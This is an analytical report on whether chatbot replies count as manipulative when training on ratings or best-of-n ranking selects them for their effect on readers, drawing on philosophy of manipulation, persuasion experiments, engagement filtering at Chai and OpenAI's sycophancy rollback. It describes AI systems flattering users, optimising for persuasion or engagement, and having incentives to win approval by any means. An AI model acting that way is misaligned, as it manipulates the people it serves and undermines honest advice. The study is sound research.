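# Selection for Effect in Training and at Generation: When a Language Model's Messages Count as Manipulative

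## The question and the background it needs

Manipulation is a form of influence that people usually distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. Some accounts, called causal-history accounts, hold that a message can be manipulative partly because it reached its audience for the effect it would have on them, and not because it shows them good reasons. These accounts run into a difficulty with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them on people's reactions to the models' output.

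A homeowner who owes $240,000 on a mortgage asks a chatbot whether to refinance, that is, to replace the loan with a new one at a lower rate. The chatbot replies that a rate one percentage point lower would save about $200 a month in interest at first. It adds that the fees come to $4,800, so the savings would cover them in about two years, and someone who expects to stay in the house longer than that should probably refinance. The figures are right and the advice is sensible.

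Suppose two systems return this paragraph, word for word. The twelve-draft system wrote twelve answers, used a program to predict how far each would move a reader's opinion, and sent the one with the highest prediction. The rating-trained system wrote one answer and sent it, and nobody compared that answer with any other. But its developer had spent months adjusting the system so that it became more likely to write answers that people rated highly.

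The homeowner cannot tell the two messages apart. The first was sent because it was more persuasive than eleven alternatives, and it is easy to feel uneasy about that. It is much less clear whether the second message should cause the same unease.

### How a language model writes a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In the standard design, described in Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Refinancing would", a model might give "save" a probability of 0.5, "lower" 0.2 and "cost" 0.1, with the rest spread over thousands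 of other tokens. If one run continues with "save" and another with "cost", the replies then diverge, because each later probability depends on all the text before it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Lambert says values between 0.7 and 1.0 are common for generating several different replies to one prompt.

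The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.5 each have about one chance in a thousand, and a paragraph of a hundred such tokens has practically zero. This is why twelve drafts all differ from one another, and why two systems would hardly ever write the same paragraph independently. The refinancing case stipulates that they do, so the wording cannot account for any difference between the messages.

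A model's policy specifies, for any prompt, how likely the model is to produce each possible reply. The policy depends on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in current systems) that training adjusts. Sampling a reply doesn't change the weights, so a thousand people who ask about refinancing may get a thousand different replies from the same policy.

Training changes a model's weights and therefore its policy. The reference model is the model as it was before the training step under discussion, and comparing the new policy with it shows how much the policy changed and in what direction. Lambert uses the term for a saved copy that developers use during training to keep the new policy from straying too far. That copy is usually the model from before the step, so the two uses usually refer to the same model.

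A reward model is a second model that reads a reply and returns a score. Developers commonly build one by asking people which of two replies they prefer and training the model to predict their preferences, but they can also train it to predict other things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with British adults about political issues and recorded each person's opinion before and after. They then trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict the change in belief.

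The score is a forecast, whichever outcome it predicts. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, regard reward models as targets for optimisation rather than as accurate representations of human values. A similar caution applies to persuasion, because the twelve-draft system sends the draft with the highest predicted effect, and the prediction may be wrong about this homeowner.

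### Two places where selection can enter

Selection for effect means producing, keeping or reinforcing messages because of what they do to an audience, such as winning its approval, keeping it using the product or changing its mind. In a language model, this can happen during training, which sets the weights, or at generation, through the choice among finished drafts.

Selection for effect enters the weights through approval training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model replies to many prompts, people or a reward model score the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT's models similarly. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful,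 safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Because correctness is not an effect on anybody, the training of a commercial chatbot is only partly selection for effect, and the proportions can shift. An update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been restraining sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

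In best-of-n selection, a system generates n replies to a prompt, scores them all and sends only the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this does not modify the underlying model, and he adds that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. The score need not measure persuasion and could instead measure whether a sum is correct. Hackenburg and colleagues did use the technique for persuasion. In some of their conditions, the system generated at least twelve candidate replies at every turn of the conversation and sent the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. Their system differs from the twelve-draft system only in subject matter.

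A second recent example, the system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), selects text on a finer scale. It first generates a pool of candidate claims. A language model instructed to judge tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and call to action then picks the most persuasive opening. In later turns it picks one to five sentences from the pool and must keep their wording intact. This system selects by written criteria, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used a predictor fitted to measured opinion change. Both systems send text that was chosen over alternatives for its persuasiveness.

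Hackenburg and colleagues list best-of-n selection among their methods of "post-training", which can be misleading because the term ordinarily covers changes to a model's weights after its first, largest round of training, and best-of-n selection leaves the weights unchanged. In another condition, they did change the weights, by training models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. A further condition combined the two methods. A model already trained on persuasive examples wrote the drafts from which the reward model chose, so selection for effect shaped its messages both in training and at generation.

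Selection in training can closely resemble selection at generation, as in rejection sampling, a training method Lambert describes. The developer draws perhaps ten to thirty replies to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best, just as in best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection would send the chosen reply to the user, but in rejection sampling the developer trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, and later users receive new replies from the updated model.

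The two systems in the refinancing case differ in more than when selection happens. The twelve-draft system selects for changed belief, while the rating-trained system was selected for approval, and a person may well approve of a reply that changes none of their beliefs. The audiences differ too, because the first system scores drafts of an answer to this homeowner's question and the second was trained on ratings people gave months earlier to answers to other questions. A cleaner comparison would use the same reward in both systems and vary only whether it is applied in training or at generation.

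### Manipulation, persuasion and the origin of a message

Guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and strategic exaggeration are the standard examples of manipulation. They seem to be neither rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, nor coercion, which leaves the person no acceptable alternative. The 2026 revision of *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts of what such tactics have in common into three rough groups. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, the second that it tricks the target into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and the third that it applies pressure short of force. None is generally accepted.

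Work on AI often turns such ideas into tests of the message and its effect on the reader. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), for example, counts an output as rationally persuasive if it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It counts an output as manipulative if the output is likely to change beliefs or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Under this test, both systems get the same verdict on the refinancing paragraph, because the same words reach the same reader.

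Measurement has the same limit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants and finance among its three domains, separates "process harm", which it estimates by counting manipulative cues in what the AI says, from "outcome harm", which it estimates by how much participants' beliefs or behaviour change. The process measure therefore covers only what appears in the conversation. A transcript of the refinancing exchange does not show the eleven discarded drafts or the months of ratings.

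Causal-history accounts consider how a message came about as well as what the transcript contains. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that "you promised to give it to me!" may belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and doubts that anyone can reliably classify it without knowing its motivation or origin. On the view he favours, very roughly, influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and an aim to reveal reasons does not explain the choice of means. He thinks this can be true of an automated system without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also treats history as relevant. It lists incentives as one of four dimensions of manipulation by AI, alongside intent, covertness and harm, and holds that understanding a system's incentives requires examining its entire training set-up.

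The choice among twelve drafts looks like the kind of origin that such accounts describe. The paragraph is accurate, but it may still be manipulative, because choosing which true facts to present can itself be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility even for purely informational "nudges". Perhaps one of the drafts lost because it mentioned that a new thirty-year loan could leave the homeowner paying interest for longer.

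When a causal-history account counts selection for effect against a message, this report calls the message tainted. The taint is inherited if the selection took place in training. "Tainted" is deliberately weaker than "wrong" or "harmful", because refinancing may be very good for the homeowner, and few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong.

### The puzzle

Put the pieces together and an argument follows:

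1. A message is tainted if selection for effect helped to bring it about.
2. Training on people's ratings is selection for effect.
3. Training on people's ratings helps to bring about every reply that a rating-trained model writes.

So every reply from such a model is tainted, not only the refinancing paragraph but also a recipe for lentil soup, a correct long division and the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Developers routinely use RLHF and similar methods, so the conclusion would cover nearly everything that people now read from chatbots.

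Klenk comes close to this puzzle when he notes a risk that his view makes generative AI systems "necessarily manipulative". He counts this against the view, because it would blur a boundary that plausibly exists between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He also places the serious cases in the future, on the grounds that systems such as ChatGPT cannot yet tune their output toward goals other than predicting text. But OpenAI reports that it trains its models partly by rewarding them for users' approval. Any account that counts training as part of a message's origin therefore already faces the risk Klenk describes.

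The argument depends heavily on the phrase "helped to bring it about". In the twelve-draft system, selection acted on the message the homeowner reads. If another draft had scored higher, the homeowner would have received that one instead. In the rating-trained system, selection acted on replies to other people's prompts and affected this paragraph only through the weights. It might have made the paragraph much more likely than it was under the reference model, slightly more likely, or less likely. The argument treats all of these cases alike.

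There are three possible positions on inherited taint. The first accepts the conclusion that every reply from a model trained for effect is tainted, including the sum and the soup. Anyone who holds this position has to explain what use the label "tainted" still has if it applies to every reply from such a model.

The opposite verdict is that selection in training never taints a reply. Only selection among actual candidates for sending would count, so the twelve-draft system's paragraph would be tainted and the rating-trained system's would not. One could still criticise a trained model's replies for deceiving or pressuring people. But a developer could then remove the taint by moving the same persuasive selection from drafting into training, even if readers' opinions shifted just as far as before.

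Another possible answer is that training for effect makes only some replies manipulative. Such training might explain a flattering opening sentence but have almost nothing to do with the quotient in a division. Applying this answer requires a way to tell whether the selection that shaped the policy also explains the content of a given message.

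## What causal-history accounts of manipulation require

The puzzle starts from the premise that a message is tainted if selection for effect helped to bring it about. The accounts philosophers have published add further conditions, and a reply from a model trained on ratings may fail one or more of them. If manipulation instead depends only on the speaker's intention, or only on the effect on the hearer, drafts and ratings matter only as evidence of that intention or effect.

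### Good arguments, chosen because they win

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the view that comes closest to dominant among philosophers, which is that people manipulate only when they intentionally bypass or subvert somebody's capacity to reason. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, retells a case of Gorin's that challenges this view. A politician wins voters over with rational arguments. She does not care whether the arguments are true, and uses them only because she thinks they are the most promising way to win the election. She does not bypass the voters' reasoning, but Klenk thinks she manipulates them. He adds a trickster who discovers that the voters are rational and fully informed, and therefore switches to rational argument. Klenk reports a "lingering sense" that this man is still manipulating, since he cares only about what works.

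Not everyone will share the sense that the politician manipulates the voters. They received arguments they could check, and a voter who learned of her motives might think less of her without feeling wronged. But causal-history accounts rely heavily on this case, because if the politician does not manipulate anyone, it is much harder to fault an accurate paragraph about refinancing for how a system came to send it.

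Klenk's own definition, the indifference view, has two clauses. The aim clause requires the influence to aim at some effect on its target, which excludes accidental effects, such as the intimidation others may feel around a very tall person. The reasons clause requires that an aim to reveal reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. The manipulator may have any goal, good or bad, and may use true or false statements.

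Under the reasons clause, influence can be manipulative even when the person has good reasons to do what the influencer wants. Parents may know that a child has good reasons to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, counts this as manipulative because the parents care about the child's reasons but not about revealing them, though he suspects that it is often permissible. The clause therefore clears the refinancing paragraph only if its capacity to show the homeowner the reasons for refinancing helps explain why the system sent it. It is not enough that the homeowner should refinance, or even that the paragraph contains the right figures.

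It is less clear how much a concern for revealing reasons must explain a speaker's choice of method for the influence not to be manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they reach their goal, but he later asks whether revealing reasons plays a "decisive role" in their choice. A commercial chatbot may well fall between the two descriptions. Its developer rewards correct answers as well as popular ones, so reasons have some influence on its training, but correctness may not have been decisive for a given habit of the model. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also rules out a verdict of "somewhat manipulative" because he holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative and only its wrongness comes in degrees. When rewards are mixed, whether the model's messages count as manipulative therefore depends largely on a threshold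 he has not set.

On Klenk's view, nobody needs to show that the training was secret, because manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, a marketing expert named Zaire begins to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. If Klenk is right about Zaire, a model's messages could still be manipulative even with a notice under the chat window that the model learned from people's ratings.

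### Aims without intentions

*(Online) Manipulation* requires the manipulator to use the influence intentionally, so a chatbot without intentions would not count as manipulative. Klenk's later work reads "aim" as function, meaning roughly what a thing is there to do. Animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals in this sense. A subscription that takes one click to start and an afternoon to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, which explains the design even if no employee set out to trap anyone.

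Recommender systems are Klenk's main example of an automated influence that meets both clauses. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people engaged, and it can offer whatever achieves this. It may offer an extremist video, and it does so without regard to whether the viewer has any reason to watch it. He concludes that the operator uses such a system manipulatively, and that one might also say the system itself functions manipulatively.

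His other example, automated A/B testing, is closer to the training of a language model. In an A/B test, a website shows some visitors one version of a page and others a second version, then compares how many in each group buy something. Some software installs the winning page automatically. That page may contain a dark pattern, a design that tricks or traps customers, even though the site's owner wanted only sales and never looked at the page. Klenk says the owner may still have acted manipulatively, out of indifference to how the page gets its results.

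A customer who arrives a month later, when the test is over, sees a page that won because of its effect on other people. The software compares nothing for this customer. If Klenk's verdict extends to the later customer, as it presumably does, then selection on one audience can count against an influence on another. The argument for inherited taint also needs selection to count against a message that was never itself compared with alternatives. The example doesn't show this, because the later customer sees the very page that won, whereas the homeowner's paragraph never competed with anything.

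### Why "it only predicts text" no longer settles the matter

When Klenk applied his view to chatbots in early 2024, he thought that they fell short of the aim clause, because they pursued no goal but predicting text. A text predictor may be as indifferent to reasons as anything could be. He compares such systems to a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, somebody who talks without regard for truth. But predicting the next word is not aiming to affect a reader. (Klenk is not quite consistent here, since he also counts it as an advantage of his view that it can capture unwitting manipulation by systems of this kind.)

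Later in the same paper, Klenk describes RLHF, the procedure that undermines this defence. He discusses it as a possible safeguard, because raters could mark outputs as manipulative and so teach the model to avoid them. He does not discuss it as a source of the aim he found missing.

Training a model to produce replies that people like seems to provide the kind of source these accounts require. Before this training, the model's probabilities estimate how a text from its training data would continue. The developer then adjusts them, partly so that people will like the replies, and they no longer simply estimate how a text would continue. The model still produces one token at a time, so "it predicts the next token" remains a fair description of its mechanism, but not a good description of its function, if a function is what a thing is there to do. Approval also counts as a form of influence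 in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, where a manipulator can aim to affect anything the target does, thinks or feels.

The reasons clause still has to be met. Suppose raters preferred certain financial answers because those answers explained the costs clearly. If a developer collects the ratings because it has no better measure of whether answers inform people, an aim to reveal reasons helps to explain the training. Another developer might collect the same ratings because customers who like the answers renew their subscriptions. Like Gorin's politician, this developer gives people reasons because doing so happens to get the result it wants.

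Both developers could end up with identical weights. It would be odd if a reply counted as manipulative when it came from one company's model but not the other's, since the companies differ only in what their managers hoped for. On Klenk's functional reading, one can avoid this problem by looking at what the reward measured and ignoring the managers' hopes. But then the answer depends on whether the ratings tracked good reasons or something that merely looked like them, and settling that requires evidence about the ratings.

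### Klenk's test, and an older one

Because an aim cannot be observed directly, Klenk proposes a test that compares what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. He treats a discrepancy as an indicator of indifference, and so of manipulation.

In the refinancing case, an adviser who wanted only to show the homeowner the relevant reasons might have written the same paragraph, or might have added that a new thirty-year loan could mean paying interest for longer. If that adviser would have added the point, its omission is the discrepancy. We have to know what it takes to reveal reasons before making the comparison, and Klenk admits that this part of his view needs more work.

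The comparison has another limitation that matters more here. It compares one text with another for a given reader, so the twelve-draft system and the rating-trained system must get the same result because they sent the same paragraph to the same homeowner. The test is meant to detect something about a message's origin, but its result does not depend on that origin. Gorin's politician also passes if her arguments are the ones an honest candidate would have given. A discrepancy may be evidence of indifference, but the absence of one does not rule indifference out.

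*(Online) Manipulation* uses a different counterfactual, in which Klenk imagines the manipulator thinking, roughly, that he would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons. This keeps the aim fixed and removes the reasons from the means. To apply it to a trained model's history, an experimenter could replace the correct figures in a reply with wrong but equally plausible ones, then check whether the raters, or the reward model that learned from them, would have scored the reply lower. If they would not, the reply's reasons did not contribute to its score.

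This older test handles history better, but it does not always agree with Klenk's own judgements. Fully informed voters would see through a bogus argument, so the trickster would not use one on them. The older test therefore implies that he does not manipulate them, but Klenk is still inclined to say that he does. The test also does not settle whether an individual reply is manipulative. It could show that a reward model is indifferent to the accuracy of financial advice without showing whether that indifference contributed to the paragraph the homeowner received.

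### The stranger and the streak of mud

Most definitions of manipulation use intentions to exclude influences that nobody would call manipulative. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson tried to do without intentions in their chapter "Manipulative Machines" (2022). They start from the idea that a thing manipulates people if it influences them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, but they recognize that this is too broad.

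Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of the argument, gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees someone who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. The chapter's other example involves no second person. A streak of mud can also affect somebody who happens to see it, but nobody would call the mud manipulative.

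Causal-history accounts count an influence as manipulation only if the behaviour that exerts it occurs partly because of its tendency to have that influence on the person "or on other entities relevantly like" them. The stranger's face and the mud don't meet this condition, since the face's effect on Daniel or people like him is not why it looks as it does, and the mud is not there because of its effect on anyone.

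They contrast this with an imaginary algorithm at Instagram. An engineer trains it to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others are appalled but keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, so there is no manipulative intention. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to, which is enough to distinguish it from the stranger at dinner.

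Selection for effect is a necessary condition for manipulation, but not a sufficient one. A physics teacher may explain gravity in a certain way because similar pupils have understood it best that way. The explanation occurs because of its effect on pupils, but it is not manipulation, because it works by getting them to think. Pepp and her co-authors keep the requirement that the behaviour tends to bypass rational decision-making, and selection for effect does not establish that. The puzzle's opening premise therefore does not follow from their view. Anyone who calls the refinancing paragraph manipulative on these grounds must find something in it that tends to bypass a homeowner's judgement, and two correct sums and a sensible rule about how long to stay are unlikely to do that.

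Their account differs from Klenk's here more than it may appear to. Gorin's politician gives arguments that engage her voters' reason, so on this account she does not manipulate them, whatever her motives, but on Klenk's view she does. For accurate and well-argued messages, this disagreement may matter more than how selection works, because such messages could be manipulative only on Klenk's view.

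### Behaviour that training rewards

Machine learning researchers often approach the same question through incentives. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. The paper gives confident language as a possible example. Models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and one explanation is that an authoritative tone led raters to approve of wrong answers.

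A more exact version uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through whatever those decisions affect, to its reward. The system has an incentive to control any feature of the world that lies on a path from its decisions to its reward. When a developer rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up clicks, one path runs from the reply to the user's opinion of it, then to the click, then to the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the user's opinion.

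If the developer uses a finished reward model instead, the path in the diagram runs from the reply to a predicted score to the reward, without passing through anyone's current opinion. Under the strict definition, the diagram then shows no incentive to change anyone's mind. Under the looser definition, there is still an incentive to write whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include whatever misled the people whose judgements it was trained on. *Characterizing Manipulation* uses the looser definition when it says that systems trained with RLHF likely have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means possible. The paper, published in 2023, also notes that nobody had yet applied these diagrams to language models.

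Neither version defines manipulation. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, for example because its training was too short or its data too limited. Conversely, a model with random weights might produce something manipulative by chance. Some incentives to influence people are also harmless. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has an incentive to change the student's beliefs about maths, and would be useless without it.

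A causal-history account requires that the model writes confidently because confidence earned reward, not only that the training set-up would have rewarded confident language more. The web is full of confident prose, and a model could have picked up the habit there before anyone rated its answers. Comparing a model with its reference model, as later experiments do, is one way to tell these explanations apart.

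In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) include something like an incentive in their definition of manipulation. They propose that an AI system's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty belief or emotion, or put them under pressure. The system need not intend to manipulate. They judge benefit by the system's objective, for instance by whether the response increases its reward. They require a benefit so that the definition covers manipulation that the objective systematically encourages and excludes mere mistakes.

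### What the training and the message must have in common

Once training is over and the weights no longer change, nothing the homeowner does can earn the model a reward. If "benefit" in Kenton and colleagues' definition meant an actual gain, a finished model could never manipulate anyone, which they can hardly have intended. "Benefit" has to mean something like "the kind of response that training rewarded". So each of these accounts needs a way to match what happened in training with what happens in the later conversation.

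Pepp and her co-authors allow the audience in training to differ from the audience at generation. Their phrase "other entities relevantly like" the target lets people who rated answers last year stand in for the homeowner. Whether those raters are relevantly like the homeowner depends on the influence. Most people enjoy praise, so a rater's liking for it is a fair guide to a stranger's. But the choices of a paid rater with no mortgage may show very little about how a worried borrower will react to a sentence that plays on the fear of losing a home. Klenk does not state that the audiences must be alike, although his A/B-testing example works best if later visitors resemble earlier ones. In the sense used in *Characterizing Manipulation*, whether an incentive exists depends on training, regardless of who reads the replies afterwards.

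Pepp and her co-authors require that the behaviour occur because of its tendency to have the same influence it is now having. In the Instagram example, the algorithm learned from viewing time and clicks. That can explain why it keeps people watching and gets them to click on advertisements for guns. It does not by itself explain an influence on how many of them buy one, because nobody measured purchases. Similarly, training a chatbot on approval may explain why it writes a sentence that makes a homeowner feel clever for asking. If the same reply also persuades the homeowner to refinance, persuading people did not earn the reward in training unless raters tended to approve of answers that had persuaded them. The same holds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the benefit, by the standard of approval, is the homeowner's satisfaction rather than the refinanced mortgage.

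Klenk's account allows a looser match. An aim to produce some effect is enough, as long as an aim to reveal reasons does not explain the choice of means. A reply written to please could then be manipulative even if nobody rated its most important consequence.

It is harder to say whether the aim must be present when the message is sent. The intentional definition in *(Online) Manipulation* requires this, because somebody has to have the intention. "Watch next" also has its aim at the moment of choice, since it picks each video for its power to engage the viewer. A finished model that samples a reply without scoring it does nothing comparable. But a functional aim need not be a current activity. A subscription designed to be tedious to cancel still serves its purpose after its designer has left the company. Similarly, the condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose concerns why a behaviour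 occurs, and the explanation can lie wholly in the past.

Klenk leaves open what determines an artefact's function. He suggests that an artefact may get its goals from its use plan, meaning what people are supposed to do with it. On that reading, a chatbot that a company offers as a source of advice has the function of advising. If the function instead depends on what the training rewarded, part of the chatbot's function is to be liked. The paragraph written by the rating-trained system could meet Klenk's reasons clause on the second reading and fail it on the first, even though the facts about its training are the same.

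A causal-history account also has to specify whether training must explain a general pattern of behaviour or a particular message. In the Instagram example, it must explain how the algorithm behaves across millions of recommendations. For a chatbot, the corresponding pattern might be a habit of ending financial answers with a firm recommendation, and the history of ratings may explain that habit very well. But the homeowner received one paragraph, with one set of figures and one piece of advice, and what caused the habit may not have caused everything in that paragraph.

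## Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts

A particular message is much easier to trace to selection when a system writes several drafts and sends one of them. The system in the refinancing case uses best-of-n selection with n = 12. Its language model writes each draft from scratch, its scoring program rates each draft's predicted effect on the reader's opinion, and the software sends the highest-rated draft.

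A draft's chance of reaching the homeowner depends on how it ranks among all the answers the model might have written. Let F be the probability that a random answer from the model scores below it. The model has twelve chances to write the draft, and the other eleven drafts all score lower with probability F^11. Selection therefore multiplies the draft's probability by 12·F^11, or by n·F^(n−1) for n drafts.

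| Share of possible answers scoring below the draft | Multiplier with 4 drafts | Multiplier with 12 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Almost 100% | 4 | 12 |

Choosing the most persuasive of twelve drafts makes the best answer twelve times more likely and a median answer about 170 times less likely. An answer has to beat roughly 80% of the alternatives before selection makes it more likely. Only rank matters, so the top answer gets the same boost however far its score is above the next one's.

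This formula assumes that scores vary continuously and that no single answer is very likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula that also works when a model has only a few possible answers. The probability that the system sends a given reply is the chance that all n drafts score no higher than it, minus the chance that they all score lower. They also show that the chosen draft beats a fresh one, by the scorer's standard, at most n/(n+1) of the time. With twelve drafts the limit is 12/13, or about 92%, because the fresh draft has at least a 1 in 13 chance of scoring as high as the best of the twelve.

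### How far twelve drafts move the policy

Writing twelve drafts and sending the best amounts to a new policy, and the KL divergence measures how far that policy is from the model's own. It is the average log-probability ratio over the replies the system sends, where the ratio is the natural logarithm of a reply's probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. By the formula above, each ratio is log n + (n−1)·log F. The winning draft's F behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For twelve drafts it is about 1.57, which corresponds to a reply becoming 4.8 times as likely.

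Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, not the exact value researchers commonly took it to be. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher. With twelve drafts, the system sends the better reply unless all twelve are the worse one, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening. The better reply's probability rises from a half to almost one, and no number of drafts could more than double it. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as drafts are added. They found a similar gap when they asked Gemma, a language model from Google, for the capital of France. That question has so few likely answers that there is little to choose from.

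The formula is very accurate for longer answers. Its error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely reply. If no paragraph about refinancing has a probability above one in a million, the error for twelve drafts is below 0.0003.

The KL divergence measures how strongly the system selected among wordings, not how persuasive they are. It would also be about 1.57 if a program ranked the drafts by an arbitrary code computed from their letters, or if a persuasion score were used to rank twelve paraphrases of the same advice. To apply a causal-history account, we also need to know what the system selected for and whether the drafts differed in any way that matters to a reader.

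### What the ranking explains

Best-of-n selection is the clearest case for a causal-history account because a log file could record why the homeowner received this paragraph. The log would contain the eleven rejected drafts, all twelve scores and the rule that sends the highest-scoring draft, so nobody would have to infer an aim from months of training. The selection also happens during the conversation, which avoids the question of whether an aim can outlast the process that produced it.

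An investigator can also check whether the ranking made a difference. If the twelve drafts all differ and the system had sent the first one instead, the homeowner would have received a different paragraph eleven times out of twelve. A more informative check is to rank the same drafts by how well they set out the reasons for and against refinancing. This makes Klenk's comparison with an adviser who wants only to reveal reasons practical, because the investigator can ask which draft that adviser would have sent. If the adviser would have sent a draft that warns about paying interest for longer, and the most persuasive draft omits the warning, the homeowner missed it because of the ranking. If the same draft ranks first both ways, the system still sent it for its persuasiveness, but no other draft would have set out the reasons better.

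The ranking explains why the homeowner received this draft instead of one of the other eleven, but not why the model wrote it. If all twelve drafts say that the fees come to $4,800, the homeowner would have read that figure whichever draft the system chose. If the twelve drafts are identical, they get the same score, and the ranking explains nothing about the message even though the system scored and ranked every draft.

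More often, the drafts will share some features and differ in others. Suppose the model leaves out the warning about interest in 30% of its drafts, and the scoring program always gives those drafts higher scores. If the model writes twelve drafts, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one lacks the warning, so selection raises the omission rate from 30% to 98.6%. If the model already left out the warning in 97% of its drafts, the same ranking could add at most three percentage points. The omission would then come almost entirely from the model's own habits, and explaining it would require looking at how the model acquired them.

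In about one case in fifteen, none of the twelve drafts scores in the top fifth of what the model could write. The highest-scoring draft then has a multiplier below one, which means that people asking this question would receive it more often if the system always sent its first draft. So selection can pick a paragraph from these twelve drafts even though the procedure makes that paragraph less likely to be sent. The puzzle's phrase "helped to bring it about" does not distinguish between picking a paragraph from a set of drafts and making it more likely to be sent.

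### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used best-of-n selection to keep users talking. The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the company had further trained on novels. At each turn it wrote four replies by default, and a much smaller model picked the one to send. One version of this smaller model learned from logged conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking. Another learned to predict whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one. Neither version needed people to rate replies for its training.

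The company gave the same chatbot to groups of users with and without the filter, so differences between the groups reflect the selection and not the model that wrote the replies. In a thirty-day test, filtering for continued conversation made conversations 23.6% longer than with no filter and raised the share of users active on day thirty by 12.1%. Filtering for replies that users would not regenerate made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised day-thirty retention by 24.7%. Filtering for both outcomes made conversations 16.8% longer and raised retention by 30.3%. "Engagement" therefore covers at least two effects, and a causal-history account would have to specify which one the ranking was selecting for.

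The selection was fairly weak at any one turn. With four drafts, a median reply is still half as likely to be sent as it would be without selection. Conversations became 6.9% longer when the app chose among eight replies instead of four, and 13.6% longer when it chose among sixteen. But extra drafts cost more money and took longer to generate, and an added delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%, so the company stayed with four.

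The paper is a company preprint, and a few of its results still have "X%" in place of a number. The abstract reports increases in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest in the tables is about 51%. More importantly for the question of manipulation, Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they came back, but not why they stayed, and either a funny reply or a plea not to leave can keep somebody talking. Klenk's verdict on YouTube's "watch next" feature would presumably extend to this filter. Pepp and her co-authors would also need evidence that the chosen replies tended to bypass people's judgement.

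In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, to study how replies change with the selection criterion. They trained a model to predict 39 things about a user's later behaviour, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning another day. They then had simulated users talk to a system that chose among four drafts, and varied only how it weighted these predictions.

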